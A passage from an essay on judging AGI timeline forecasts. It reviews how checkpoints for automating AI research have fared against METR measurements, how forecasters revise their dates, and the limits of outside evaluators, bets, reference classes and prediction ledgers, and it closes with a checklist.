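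Even 27 hours is well short of the September checkpoint. Greenblatt halved METR's figures to estimate how AI would do on ordinary engineering tasks inside an AI company. That gives 13.5 hours, less than two working days, which is slightly beyond the March checkpoint and far short of June's two weeks. Anthropic's unreleased models may do better, but halving could also be too generous. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's tests with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks AI managed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google.

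The evidence on speed suggests the opposite. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that AI would have to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast for the company's progress to double in speed, as METR estimated it had. The researchers' speed-up must be larger because progress also depends on computing power and each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally reported that AI made them about twelve times as fast.

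Greenblatt used a similar conversion in 2025, when he wrote that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. Lifland and his colleagues now estimate that AI is speeding up progress by that much. If both are right, Anthropic's engineers are working about ten times as fast as they would without AI, which is about twice the speed-up the September checkpoint required. Greenblatt had put the chance of a speed-up of more than ten times by the end of 2026 at about 15%.

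Greenblatt's slower timeline has done better on the length of tasks, while the one he constructed for Anthropic has done better on speed. Both could be right, because an AI that needs frequent supervision can still save researchers a lot of time. But the evidence on speed comes largely from staff impressions and documents that outsiders can't see, and Lifland and colleagues warn that the staff may be overestimating.

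AI does not seem to have met the December checkpoint of doing virtually all research engineering. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and thought it unlikely, though it was uncertain, that the model could fully automate AI research (METR, 2026). Full automation is the harder February checkpoint, but other tests suggest that AI still has trouble with judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

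Anthropic's prediction still has until July 2027 to come true under Greenblatt's rule. Someone judging it on task length alone would probably have dismissed it already, which seems premature given the evidence on speed.

### Changing a forecast in public

Greenblatt has moved his own forecast both earlier and later. In August 2025 he moved it later, according to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). At the pace he was then extrapolating, it would be another four years before AI could complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability.

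By spring 2026 he had moved his forecast much earlier. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives the latest full version. He puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at about 26%, up from around 15%. His median is early 2031 for a weaker milestone, the point at which the leading AI company would do better to fire all its human researchers and programmers than to go back to AI from 2020.

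Greenblatt also found that he had underestimated how long a software task AI could handle when it could easily check its own work and didn't need new ideas. He had expected such tasks to be about four times as long as those in METR's tests, but the ratio seemed to be about twenty. An AI can keep testing and repairing this kind of work until it succeeds, even if it often makes poor decisions. When Greenblatt tried to get AI to do small safety research projects, however, poor judgment was the biggest obstacle.

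This forecast predates METR's November report. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a post whose title says Greenblatt would "radically shorten" his timelines if Anthropic's Mythos model really made its employees four times as productive. If he believes even half of the twelvefold speed-up staff now report, his next forecast should give a date well before 2031.

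A public record like this shows when speakers quietly replace an old date. A forecaster can still game the record by revising so often that some version is always close to the truth, or by moving to the right answer just before the event. Fair scoring therefore has to account for how long the forecaster held each view.

A series of small delays doesn't necessarily mean bad faith. Greenblatt said in advance that during 2026 he would probably push his predicted date back slightly, which was consistent because he also saw a smaller chance of moving it much earlier. For example, an 80% chance of a six-month delay balances a 20% chance of moving the date two years earlier (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 × 2). Most honest forecasters in that position will report a delay.

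Forecasters can also be too quick to admit mistakes. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of a result between 15 and 40 hours. In March one model reached about 12 hours, though the measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) then called her software forecasts "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to her original number, though the tests have changed.

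### Outside judges

An outside judge can catch a company that declares success too easily or acknowledges a warning sign too late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and other internal data that Anthropic provided. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed a threshold meant to give early warning.

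The company still decides what the outside evaluator may see and publish. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had secured the right to disclose the removal and state its main conclusions, which is much better than silent editing. But readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says is open to several interpretations.

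Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of the Mythos 5.2 evaluation, although METR approved the final text and received no payment. Before relying on an evaluator, a reader should find out who pays them, who can change their text and whether they can say publicly that something is missing.

### Bets

A bet makes a wrong prediction cost money, and its odds give some indication of how likely each side thinks the outcome is. Gary Marcus has offered several. In 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AI would not reach human level by 2029, and proposed five tests, including whether an AI could cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen. Musk didn't accept that bet or the larger one Marcus offered in 2024.

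Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a bet with Marcus in December 2024. They listed ten tasks, such as writing long, bug-free programs from a description and writing screenplays good enough for an Oscar. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

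If only the money matters, Brundage should accept these terms only if he thinks AI has at least a 91% chance of succeeding (20 / 22). Marcus should accept them if he thinks AI has more than a 9% chance of failing, so even someone who thought AI would probably succeed could reasonably take his side. The bet is therefore strong evidence of Brundage's confidence but very weak evidence of Marcus's doubt. Either man may also have valued the publicity, and they may argue at length over whether a screenplay deserves an Oscar.

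Rich people can bet sums they won't miss, and anyone can offer a bet on terms that no one will accept, then boast that the other side refused. A founder can say that owning shares in the company is already a far larger bet, but those shares can gain value even if every announced date turns out to be wrong.

Bets are also awkward for people who predict catastrophe, since they could not collect if they won. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky got around this by having Caplan pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. Without the catastrophe, this amounts to a loan at about 5.5% interest a year above inflation, and someone who simply needed $100 might have accepted similar terms.

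Long bets can settle too late to inform the decisions that depend on them. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026), the journalist Timothy Lee mentions winning a bet about autonomous vehicles that he made with a friend in 2010. The bet came due in March 2026, by which time most companies relying on either forecast would have had to make their decisions.

### Similar past projects

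Daniel Kahneman describes a team he belonged to in Israel that was writing a school curriculum. Its members estimated they needed another eighteen months to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked one member, who knew about similar teams, how those teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the others had taken seven to ten years. The member had not used this knowledge in his own estimate. The team carried on and needed eight more years.

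Planners have turned this kind of comparison into a procedure. They find a group of similar finished projects, see how far the results differed from the forecasts, and adjust the new forecast accordingly. In 2004 Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI did this for the British government, advising planners to add 40% to a railway's estimated cost if they could accept an even chance of overspending, and 57% if they could accept only a 20% chance. Planners can make this correction without deciding whether the railway's promoters are honest.

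Comparison with past cases works less well for AGI because people can choose the cases that suit them. A sceptic can use the AI predictions of the 1960s and add decades. Someone applying Todd's rule for AI company leaders would allow up to three times the announced wait. Someone looking only at mathematics tests since 2025 might move the date earlier. None of these comparisons includes a finished AGI project, so it helps to ask what date a different comparison would have given and whether the speaker chose this one before seeing the result.

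### Ledgers of predictions

Public ledgers are supposed to save readers from looking up each speaker's old claims. Each entry in AI Forecast Ledger helpfully shows the grading rule, the evidence with archived copies, and past changes to the verdict. As a check, two AI models also grade some of the claims without seeing the ledger's verdicts.

However, its compilers wrote some of the rules after the result was known. They added Hinton's forecast about radiologists in June 2026, five years after its deadline, so the history page cannot show whether they would have chosen in 2016 to grade it by the number of radiologists.

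Compilers can also create almost any success rate by choosing which predictions to include. If 100 people each make one prediction and 50 come true, a compiler who records 5 of the successes and 20 of the failures will publish a success rate of 20% without misgrading any. Favoring the "loudest" predictions, as AI Forecast Ledger does, could distort the success rate in this way even if nobody means to mislead.

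A ledger's score also depends on when someone reads it. A forecast that something will happen by 2030 can be proved right early but can't be proved wrong until 2030, and the reverse is true of a forecast that it won't. If AI keeps progressing quickly, a ledger that counts only settled forecasts will therefore show optimists' successes and sceptics' failures first.

AI Forecast Ledger marks each entry as a hit or a miss, regardless of how likely the speaker said the outcome was. A better ledger would record every dated claim by a fixed list of people on the day they make it, including claims that something will not happen. Each entry would include the speaker's probability and a grading rule set before the result is known, with the speaker's agreement if possible.

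### Acting on the date

If speakers really expect AGI in three years, their plans should show it. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo wrote in February 2024 that he expected to need some money within about three years because he thought the chance of AGI would reach 50% by then. A private financial choice like this does little to promote anything, so it is fairly good evidence of sincerity, but it is no evidence that the date is right.

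Companies' actions are harder to interpret. When Pachocki announced OpenAI's research dates, he said the company planned its work around them. But data centres can also serve existing customers, and a large building programme may help attract more investors. An executive who bets other people's money on an early date also risks less than one who bets their own.

Someone who acts only partly on a forecast may still believe it. A person who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 also gives it a 50% chance of not arriving by then, so it makes sense for them to keep paying into a pension.

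### A checklist for a new date

- What exactly has to happen by the date, and could an outsider tell whether it had?
- Is the date a forecast, a goal or a promise? If it is a forecast, what is the probability?
- What should happen within the next year if the date is right, but probably won't if it is wrong?
- What date did the speaker give last time, and have they explained the change?
- Who will decide whether the prediction came true, and can the speaker edit or withhold the evidence?
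- What will the speaker lose if the date passes, and have they accepted a bet at odds that match their confidence?
- How late were similar projects, and would another reasonable comparison change the answer?
- Has the speaker done anything that would be costly if the date were wrong?
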